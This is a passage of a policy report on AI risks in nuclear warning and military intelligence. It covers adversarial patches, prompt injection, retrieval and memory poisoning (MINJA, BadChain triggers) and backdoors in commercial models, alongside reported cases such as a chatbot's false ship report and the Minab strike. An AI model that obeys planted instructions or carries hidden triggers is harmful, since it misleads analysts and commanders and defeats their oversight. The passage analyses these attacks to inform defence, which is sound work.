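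Shrestha and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on two model cars and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. They detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12 percent success rate their simulation had predicted.

Distance weakens a patch because its details blur together. In the simulated images, where each pixel covered about 5.6 centimetres, a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite photograph with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about seven. An adversary could use a much larger pattern, but a person viewing the image would be more likely to notice it.

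An attacker who can edit image files inside a shared data pipeline has a far easier task than one who must disguise the vehicle itself. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable patch meant for every vehicle succeeded on ten of them. The alarming results from digital experiments are therefore a better guide to what a network intruder could do than to what a missile brigade could do by painting its vehicles.

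Synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes, is valuable for watching mobile launchers because it works at night and through cloud, but the software that classifies its images can also fail. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, found that one such classifier relied more on the background than on the target. They designed an attack that slightly warps the image, which again requires access to the file. A classifier that relies on the background could also fail without an attack if a launcher moves onto terrain unlike that in its training images.

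An adversary can use physical decoys without knowing how the model works. A dummy launcher with metal parts can look real to both a camera and a radar, and enough of them would inflate the count of the adversary's forces or hide which launchers had moved. Fooling an infrared warning satellite from the ground is much harder, because the decoy would have to move like a rocket. Deception is easier above the atmosphere, where a missile can release light decoys that follow the same path as its warhead because there is no air to slow them. These decoys are mainly a problem for missile defence, but they could also exaggerate the size of an attack reported to a president.

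Developers can defend a classifier by adding adversarial images to its training data. This takes more computing, often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and protects best against the kinds of attack the developers included. Comparing different sensors is more reliable, because deceptive paint that works on camera images may not change a radar echo. However, it requires a second satellite pass, which may come hours later, after the launcher has left. A person can also examine every image, but that uses up most of the time the software saved.

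### False documents, synthetic images and prompt injection

An attacker may be able to mislead a language model that reads reports just by publishing something the system will collect. Writing a false news article about troop movements requires no technical skill, and the model can summarise it perfectly and still give the analyst a false picture. Intelligence services have always faced planted stories, but Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that adversaries can use AI to run large disinformation campaigns at low cost. A hundred differently worded articles can look like independent sources even if one program wrote them all.

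Synthetic satellite photographs raise the same problem. A fake picture of launchers on a road could reach an analyst through social media. If an intruder put it into a commercial supplier's feed, it would also carry the supplier's name. The picture would probably cause a false strategic warning, although a fake picture of launchers still in their garrison could hide a real departure. Suppliers can digitally sign images as they arrive from the satellite, which would expose later changes. Analysts can also compare a picture with another company's, if that company had a satellite overhead at about the right time.

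Prompt injection is different because the planted text changes what the model does as well as what it reads about. A language model receives an analyst's instructions and the reports to be summarised as a single stream of text. It may therefore treat a sentence in a report as an instruction, such as one to leave a subject out of the summary. Reese and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in shared settings files, and AI coding assistants then produced insecure code. A person who opened one of the files would have seen nothing unusual.

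When a language model relies on a search system, a small amount of planted text can be very effective. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, cites an attack that succeeded at a high rate by adding very few entries to the database a model searched, without retraining the model. A few entries can be enough because the search program passes on only the passages that best match the question. If an archive holds a million reports and the model receives five, the planted text only has to rank among those five.

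AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, give attackers another way in because they often keep notes for later use. Reese and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that planted false records in an agent's memory through ordinary use, without permission to edit the memory. The agent could then retrieve those records weeks later while working for another user.

An experiment called BadChain showed that text planted in a prompt can steer a model's reasoning. Its designers gave language models a prompt containing several worked examples, some of which included an extra, wrong step linked to a trigger phrase. When a later question contained the phrase, the model tended to copy the wrong step and reach the attacker's answer. Reese and colleagues report that this worked 97 percent of the time on average with GPT-4, and that models that were better at reasoning were more susceptible.

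GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure may not hold for current models. The attacker also had to control the worked examples. In an intelligence service, that would mean changing a template that analysts share, which is harder than publishing a false article but could affect everyone who used the template.

Software can strip out invisible characters and mark outside text as untrusted. Developers can also prevent the model that reads such text from sending messages or changing records, which limits the damage from a successful injection to one summary but makes the model less useful as an agent. None of these measures guarantees safety, because the model still has to process the text to summarise it.

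Another approach is to check whether a model's conclusion follows from its stated reasons. This can expose a trigger that makes the model jump to an answer, but it doesn't help with a false document, because a model can reason soundly from one to a false conclusion. Limiting the archive to vetted reports would keep out many false documents. In a crisis, however, the newest reports matter most, and nobody has had time to vet them.

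### How far the results carry over to classified systems

None of these experiments involved a real nuclear warning system. Such a system would be harder to attack in some ways, because classified networks are closed to outsiders, their data comes from trained specialists, and an attacker can't practise on a secret model. But each of these protections leaves some kinds of attack almost unaffected.

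A closed network keeps out most people who would edit files or parameters. It gives much less protection against decoys and false documents, because an intelligence system must bring in information about the outside world, and the guards between networks can't verify it. Staff and contractors already have access to the network, which is why Reese and colleagues treat insiders as a threat comparable to outside attackers.

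Carefully chosen data is much safer than text collected from the open web, but an insider could still corrupt it. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so the insider would not need to corrupt much of it. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, although researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web.

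Security clearances also cannot stop an adversary from influencing the data, because the pictures show the adversary's own equipment. If its launchers always appear beside the same support vehicles in peacetime, a classifier may learn to recognise the vehicles rather than the launchers. The adversary also decides how to fly the test missiles that warning software learns from. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking which parts of an image or signal the classifier relies on, but they have to know what to look for.

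Secrecy about the model helps most against adversarial inputs. Shrestha and colleagues designed patches for two image models that shared part of their structure. One patch beat an ordinary decal by 15 percentage points on the model it was designed for, but by only 3 points on the other. An adversary who had to guess which model the Pentagon used would probably do badly with a printed patch. Secrecy helps less if the model is a modified version of a public one, because the adversary can practise on the original.

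### The argument against commercial models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that commercial foundation models introduce weaknesses that a military user can't remove. Foundation models are large general-purpose models from which companies build many products. The argument starts from traceability, the requirement that the makers of a military or safety-critical system document everything that went into it. Commercial developers train on vast amounts of web text, and many unidentified workers label the data and rate the model's answers. A military buyer can't trace all of this, so it can't show that nobody planted anything harmful.

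They argue that fine-tuning the model on military data doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can bypass safeguards that developers add later. They conclude that militaries may have to separate their AI from commercial foundation models altogether. In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West add that general tests of a model's abilities can't replace testing for a specific military use. They also cite Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that security weaknesses are built into commercial models and advised against using them in operations.

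The same paper sets out the failure rates that safety engineers accept in critical equipment. The strictest level allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Engineers can test for random faults at that rate, though it takes tens of thousands of trials. They can't test for a hidden trigger this way, because the system would pass even a million tests that didn't contain the trigger. This limit on testing is the strongest support for the AI Now argument, and it holds even though nobody has found such a trigger in real use.

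Other parts of the argument are weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues write that attackers can always devise attacks that work on all existing foundation models. That may be a fair warning about text prompts, but printed patches transfer poorly, which shows that it doesn't apply to every kind of AI. They also concede that models built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. Such models would also have their own contractors and insiders.

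Separation is harder for some kinds of software than for others. A classifier that recognises launchers is small enough for a government to train on images it has collected and labelled itself. A capable language model requires far more text than any military archive holds, so a military-only version would either perform worse or learn from the same open web. The Pentagon has moved away from separation by putting commercial language models on its classified networks.

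Kunertova disagrees with AI Now about how new the danger is. In her assessment for NATO, military AI creates no vulnerabilities that are fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, and people remain easier to attack than data, models or computers. But an attack can do more harm once commanders depend on the software. She is right that the methods of attack are familiar, since bribery, stolen passwords and planted stories all predate AI, but a corrupted model is harder to repair. Engineers who find malicious code in an ordinary program can usually delete it and inspect what remains. They can't yet do that reliably with a trigger spread across billions of parameters.

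Kunertova also warns that interference with a complex AI system can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. An adversary could exploit this without attacking anything, by claiming to have planted a trigger in a rival's warning software. The rival's engineers would have no certain way to disprove the claim, and commanders would have to choose between using software they no longer trusted and switching it off, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Keeping an older system with fixed rules in working order would make switching it off less dangerous, but the government would have to pay for both systems and train crews on each.

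## How a false AI assessment gets past human analysts

A language model can produce a false assessment without anyone tampering with it. Whether the mistake does harm depends largely on the people who read it next. Intelligence services employ analysts, editors and watch officers partly to catch errors, but each tends to see a more polished version of the claim than the previous reader did, and less of the evidence behind it.

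### From guess to accepted fact

Suppose an analyst asks a model what a ship is carrying. The model links a vague entry in a cargo list to a phrase in an intercepted message and returns the answer that the cargo is "possibly" machinery for enriching uranium. The analyst copies the answer into a report but drops "possibly" to keep the summary line short. A briefer at another command reads only the summary line. Nothing on the page shows that the claim began as a model's guess.

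Uncertainty can also get lost when a conclusion depends on several judgements. The claim about the ship depends on three: that the entry refers to a particular machine, that the machine can enrich uranium, and that the buyer wants it for weapons. If each is 80 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. A writer who has called each judgement "likely" may well call the conclusion likely too.

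Then other people repeat the claim. Suppose that, before any report arrives, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a suspicious ship is carrying weapons parts, and that a report of such parts is ten times as likely if they are aboard as if they aren't. One report raises the chance to about 9 percent, and three independent reports would raise it to 91 percent. But if the second and third reports copied the first, the chance is still about 9 percent, and a reader who counts three sources will be far too confident.

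Analysts call it circular reporting when copies of one report are mistaken for independent sources. The problem is much older than AI, but it is harder to spot when a language model has reworded each copy. A model that searches an archive may also find a report that an earlier model wrote, and cite it as evidence. Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of events.

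In 2024 the CIA's first chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, recommended treating generative models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of American intelligence analysts were by then using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that ran on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data. Someone reading an answer in a chat window can easily follow Mulchandani's advice, but it doesn't help someone who receives the same answer as a finished report and doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

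### The Chinese ship report

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a case that took much the same course. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

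According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026).

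Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely only shortly before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped produce the report and found the chatbot's error. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

All of this rests on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints an extract from CNN's article that gives the number of sources for each claim. All four said that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other, said that military aircraft were already in the air. A single source supplied the two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second phrase is a judgement, because although boarding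 a Chinese ship would have risked a serious crisis, nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting.

No official account confirms the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the weapons components or misread an ambiguous entry for something real, such as industrial equipment with civilian and military uses.

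It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its access to classified intercepts suggests it ran on a government network, but that would not necessarily make it more reliable. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not always fundamentally different from commercial ones.

Other news outlets repeated the story within days, but their articles add no confirmation because they relied on CNN. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* also mistakenly says that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. According to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered the problem.

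The case involved ordinary military intelligence, not NC3. The report was about nuclear components, but the sources described no role for nuclear forces or missile-warning sensors. The case is relevant because strategic warning draws on the same kind of written reports, including some from commands with no nuclear role.

The late discovery suggests that no earlier step required anyone to compare the claim with the manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Officials had time to catch the error because a cargo ship is slow and they could cancel the boarding until the last moment.

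### The school strike in Minab

The second case from the Iran war began with outdated American military records, which still listed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The building had once been part of a Guard base. On 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

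The information needed to correct the record was available. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

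Reporters disagree about how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists. By their account, the compound was probably on a list the United States had built over decades, and the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have checked the list again in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

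According to later reporting, AI played a larger part. Bloomberg's sources, whom EconoTimes describes as people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said the Maven Smart System had listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and plan strikes. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the missing assessment to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

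Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to American press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

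The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency". The alerts may have belonged to a different program from Maven, which would explain why some staff thought Maven had detected no problems. In either case, more warnings would not have helped people who were already dismissing them.

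The accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People let the record go out of date, and Maven then presented it as a current recommendation. Albergotti wrote within three weeks of the strike. Bloomberg reported later, and its sources had taken part in the review, so they were probably better placed to judge what Maven did. But both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

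Reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, one of the models inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for the system. Neither account shows that a language model invented the target.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike. If so, that person relied on the same false record as the software. Speed may have made the error harder to catch, since Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If ten reviewers worked around the clock for two days, they would have 29 minutes per target to check 1,000 targets, but less than ten minutes per target to check 3,000. Lawfare argues that AI allows bad data to produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale.

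### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, as the ship's analyst did, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, as some of Central Command's staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Anecdotes can't show how common the tendency is or who is most prone to it, so psychologists and political scientists study it in experiments.

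The largest such study on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and the experimenters varied how competent the adviser was said to be. They also measured participants' existing knowledge of AI and experience with it.

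People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their grasp of a subject. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on AI.

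The result suggests that short training courses might make cautious officers overconfident. It does not prove this, because the experimenters did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who already knew more about it may have differed in other ways, such as education or profession. The participants also had no military duty and faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Public experience of AI has changed so much since the study that its figures for the proportion of people at each level of knowledge are probably out of date.

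*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use language models, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half the trials. The experimenters had secretly instructed the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

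In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using it also made people more confident, even when they had just made a mistake. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the assistant's answer with little scrutiny. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for correct answers and feedback on each answer. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate.

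These figures also support using AI. If the gains and losses stayed the same, an assistant that was right more than about 38 percent of the time would improve average accuracy, and current models do far better than that on most questions. But average accuracy is a poor guide in nuclear warning, where one confident false assessment could matter more than hundreds of good summaries.

Neither study tested trained warning officers. They know their equipment, work in teams and rehearse false alarms, which should make them more sceptical than a volunteer alone at a computer. But they also work under far more pressure and may see the same software give correct results every day for years. If CNN's sources are right, the Chinese ship case shows that a professional intelligence analyst can accept a chatbot's error, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

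Reviewers may also check a more accurate tool less carefully. Suppose a model produces 1,000 assessments, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so ten false assessments get through. A better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000, but reviewers who rarely find any grow careless and catch only 20 percent, so eight get through. The better model makes one-fifth as many errors, but the people who depend on it receive almost as many false assessments.

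### Remedies and the time they need

A report can show where each claim came from and how certain it is. The report on the Chinese ship could have printed the manifest entry beside the conclusion and marked which words the model had inferred. A reader who knew about cargo might then have seen the mistake at once. This information has to stay with the claim when someone copies it into another document, because the people furthest from the evidence need it most. Some readers lack clearance to see the intercepts behind a claim, so they know that a source exists but can't judge it.

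A citation helps only a reader who has time to check it. If a summary relies on 20 reports and each takes three minutes to read, checking them all takes an hour. A president with seven minutes could read two. Duty officers preparing the president's briefing have little more time, and they may have to reduce a careful statement of uncertainty to a single word.

A second analyst can catch errors the first missed if the second analysis is independent. The second analyst should start from the original evidence, without seeing the first conclusion, and should not ask the same model, which could repeat its mistake.

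For strategic warning, a command could often spend a day on a second analysis of a claim that launchers had dispersed. When missiles may already be in flight, both analyses have to run at once, and someone has to resolve any disagreement within minutes. The separate infrared and radar results that officers use to confirm an attack are more practical at that speed, because each is ready without anyone rereading an archive.

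Instructors can train analysts to find errors by planting false claims in realistic exercises and recording how many they catch. The results also show whether a team's vigilance is declining. Exercises must stay separate from live systems, as NORAD's false alarm of 1979 showed. Training remains more useful under time pressure than the other remedies, because people fall back on what they have rehearsed. But it can't give analysts time for a check that takes twenty minutes, and instructors can't be sure that the errors they invent resemble those a new model will make.

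All these measures require time for checking, some of which organisations can create. A command could refuse to act on an AI-assisted claim until a named person had compared it with the original source. It could also use the hours that software saves on drafting to verify the results, instead of producing more reports or targets. A rule requiring checks can still fail if officials under pressure treat it as an obstacle, as the reported decision to ignore alerts before the Minab strike shows. Allowing exceptions only with a senior officer's signature would at least make someone responsible for skipping the check.

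After a suspected launch, the missile's flight time limits how long officers have to check the warning, and no rule can extend it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could check the computer's alarm against the satellite picture, but an officer reading an AI-written assessment would have no similarly quick check unless someone had prepared one in advance. Analysts therefore need to use the days or weeks before a suspected launch to question the background assessment of the adversary's intentions.

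## How rivals respond to AI-aided surveillance of their nuclear forces

Accurate intelligence can also be dangerous. If American software could find China's missile launchers, American forces could aim at them, and fear of a strike might lead China to act long before anyone attacked. Secrecy makes the fear worse because Chinese planners have to guess how well the software works.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say they doubt that AI could make possible a "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. But a state may change how it handles its weapons even if the threat never becomes real.

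### What a threatened state can do

A rival's quickest response is to disperse its launchers. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the American think tank CSIS after Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, uses a 2020 model by Wu Riqiang to simulate an American strike on China. Very few of China's mobile long-range missiles survive if the strike catches them in their peacetime garrisons. If they are on high alert, at most 22 launchers survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These figures assume that American surveillance keeps improving, and they don't isolate the effect of AI. Because more launchers survive on alert, China has a strong reason to move them early in a crisis, but American analysts may read that movement as preparation for an attack.

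A state can also plan to fire sooner. China is building hundreds of missile silos, which satellites can easily find. CSIS expects no more than two or three silo-based missiles to survive a first strike, even if China loads all its new silos. To avoid losing the others, China would have to launch on warning, with little time to find out whether the warning was false.

If leaders fear that an attack will kill them or cut their communications, they can delegate the authority to launch. Austin Long, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that the United States has at times delegated this authority to lower commanders. Soviet leaders, who had no clear succession and distrusted their officers, instead built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Delegation makes retaliation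 more certain but also gives more people or machines the chance to start a nuclear war by mistake.

Rivals can respond more safely with quieter submarines, deeper shelters and more decoys, but most of these measures take years, so a frightened government in a crisis is left mainly with fast, risky options.

### The case that AI threatens hidden weapons

American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect more data on mobile launchers than analysts can examine. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers in public, so developers have pictures to train a classifier on. The classifier could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard.

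Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that such surveillance endangers mobile missiles. As *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains, they assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft help fill the gaps. In 24 minutes, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could get 16 kilometres away, leaving about 800 square kilometres to search. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, covering that area would take more than ten warheads per launcher, or over 1,000 for a force of 100. If software could work out which road the launcher had taken, one or two warheads might be enough.

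States have previously found forces that their rivals meant to hide. During part of the Cold War, American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines so successfully that Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said the navy could "know exactly where they were". In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of the force.

The Israeli campaign also supports the opposite argument. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran and had smuggled drones into the country, yet by its own count two-thirds of Iran's missile launchers survived. Although that was a success against conventional missiles, the same survival rate would be catastrophic if the missiles were nuclear.

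### Why finding most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The attacker should expect to miss five. The chance of finding them all is

$$P(\text{all found})=0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percent. Even much better tracking leaves a serious risk:

| Chance of locating each launcher | Expected number missed, out of 100 | Chance of locating all 100 |
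|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker can locate a launcher and still fail to destroy it. If each attack on a located launcher has a 90 percent chance of success, the number expected to survive at 95 percent tracking rises from five to between 14 and 15. The attacker must also destroy the silos, bombers and submarines at about the same time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may not be if the same software tracks every launcher. A tracking system might find all 100 launchers 95 percent of the time and, because of one common fault, find none the other 5 percent. Each launcher would still have a 95 percent chance of discovery, but the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of complete success and a 5 percent chance of facing the whole force. The attacker could not rehearse the attack to learn whether its system's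 errors were independent or shared. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's output as showing where all of China's weapons were.

However, a leader who believes nuclear war is unavoidable may strike first even if some launchers would survive, because destroying 95 would look better than destroying none. Strategists call this damage limitation. A rival that fears such a strike might disperse its launchers or fire early, even if a perfect first strike is impossible.

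### Tracking launchers by radar satellite

Radar satellites can look for launchers at night and through cloud. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) points out, however, that one radar mode detects only moving targets, so a launcher disappears when it parks, and another has a limited field of view. AI could help by directing the second mode to the place where a vehicle stopped.

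MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimated that continuous tracking of launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and ran repeated simulations to see how often they would detect launchers, then modelled how an attacker would use warheads to cover the remaining area where launchers might be, against both an equal and a weaker nuclear power.

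Cheaper satellites could reduce the system's price, but MacDonald also found it vulnerable to countermeasures that cost little or that states already have. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles. Driving launchers faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached. Better software can recognise a launcher from a fainter radar echo, but this doesn't help when the launcher is in a tunnel and returns no echo.

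In an earlier study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took simple countermeasures. But Li found that the missiles' survival was still not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker with enough weapons can bombard an area without knowing exactly where the launcher is, which is probably why Li and the CSIS model are less reassuring than MacDonald's cost estimate.

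### Searching for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searching vessel's position. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

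Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why searching takes so long. A hunter who sweeps an area once would find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may slip into water that the hunter has already searched. In the standard model of random search, the chance of finding it by time $t$ is

$$P(t)=1-e^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. Reaching 95 percent takes about three sweeps' worth of time, and 99 percent takes more than four and a half. For ten submarines, a 95 percent chance of finding each one gives only a 60 percent chance of finding them all, and the hunter would have to keep trailing the early finds while looking for the rest.

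This model favors the hunter because it assumes a sensor that never misses within its range, no false alarms, and a submarine that does not try to evade. Real sonar software may make a million decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. Even one error in a million would produce 24 false contacts a day. The defender can add more by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs can fail even with unlimited computing power.

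Defenders can use the same technology, often more easily. Russia and China keep many of their missile submarines in "bastions", home waters that they protect with aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. An American submarine searching a bastion risks running into those sensors. If it is three times as likely to meet a sensor as to find its target in any given hour, the defenders have a 75 percent chance of detecting it before it finds the target. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

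A more recent study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), agrees. Sanchez found that, among the technologies analysts most often say could expose submarines, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and calls the gain evolutionary, not revolutionary. An earlier summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains that quantum sensors don't address the present limits on detection, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. The assessment of AI relies on unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough could change it.

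Chinese researchers have published a much more alarming estimate, that an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Chen reported on their study in the South China Morning Post in September 2025 (*AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*). According to Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*, the team came from a helicopter research institute and got the figure from simulations. Such a result depends heavily on how much ocean the simulated hunters had to search. Even if the figure is right, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived.

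CSIS considers China's submarines probably not survivable because they are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and adds that their missiles can't reach most of the United States from protected waters. Stefanick thinks the newest submarines are getting quieter and that finding them could take many months unless American submarines trailed them from port. The noise data is old and partly contradictory, so neither view is certain.

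The strongest reason to doubt a 20-year forecast is that AI may speed up research itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that AI agents could easily try thousands of ideas for defeating a country's defences, including new ways of identifying undersea vehicles. A new submarine class takes over a decade to build and serves for much of a century, so a country hiding its submarines might be unable to adapt in time. But this argument depends on each idea being easy to check. Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, a new detection method has to work against real submarines at sea. Software trained on old recordings may also become less reliable, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming will alter how sound travels underwater.

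### Attacks on systems with two uses

A state that fears satellite tracking can attack the satellites. Lalwani suggests that it might do so in a crisis to move its launchers undetected. The satellites' owner would lose surveillance just as the launchers left their garrisons, and might conclude that the launchers were about to fire.

The same confusion can arise when nobody is thinking about nuclear weapons. Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war. American infrared satellites detect Chinese conventional missiles and help missile defences shoot them down, so China destroys one of the satellites. That satellite would also warn of a nuclear attack on the American mainland, so Washington can't tell whether China wanted to protect its conventional missiles or to blind the United States before a nuclear strike.

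James Acton, who set out this danger in his work on entanglement, calls it misinterpreted warning. The attacker may not realise how the strike looks, because it chose the target for its conventional value. Washington might then disperse its bombers or threaten nuclear retaliation, and Beijing might take those steps as proof that America was preparing to strike first.

AI could make unintended strikes on a rival's nuclear command system more likely. Ford (2026), a former senior State Department official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that software trained to win a conventional battle may recommend striking command centres that also control nuclear forces. If it produces targets faster than people can review them, commanders may not notice that a target has a nuclear role. Ford considers this a greater risk than AI inside nuclear command.

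No war has tested the argument. After losing one satellite, the United States would still have its radars and other satellites, and officials would know that a conventional war was under way, which could explain the loss without a nuclear motive. Acton's scenario becomes more plausible as losses mount, because each loss removes some of the evidence that could show the attack was limited.

### Espionage that looks like sabotage

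Breaking into a rival's command network may be an easier way to find its submarines than searching the ocean. A navy has to communicate with its submarines, and Winter-Levy suggests that AI could help intruders get into the systems it uses to do so. Any records of past patrols they found would also be excellent training data for tracking software.

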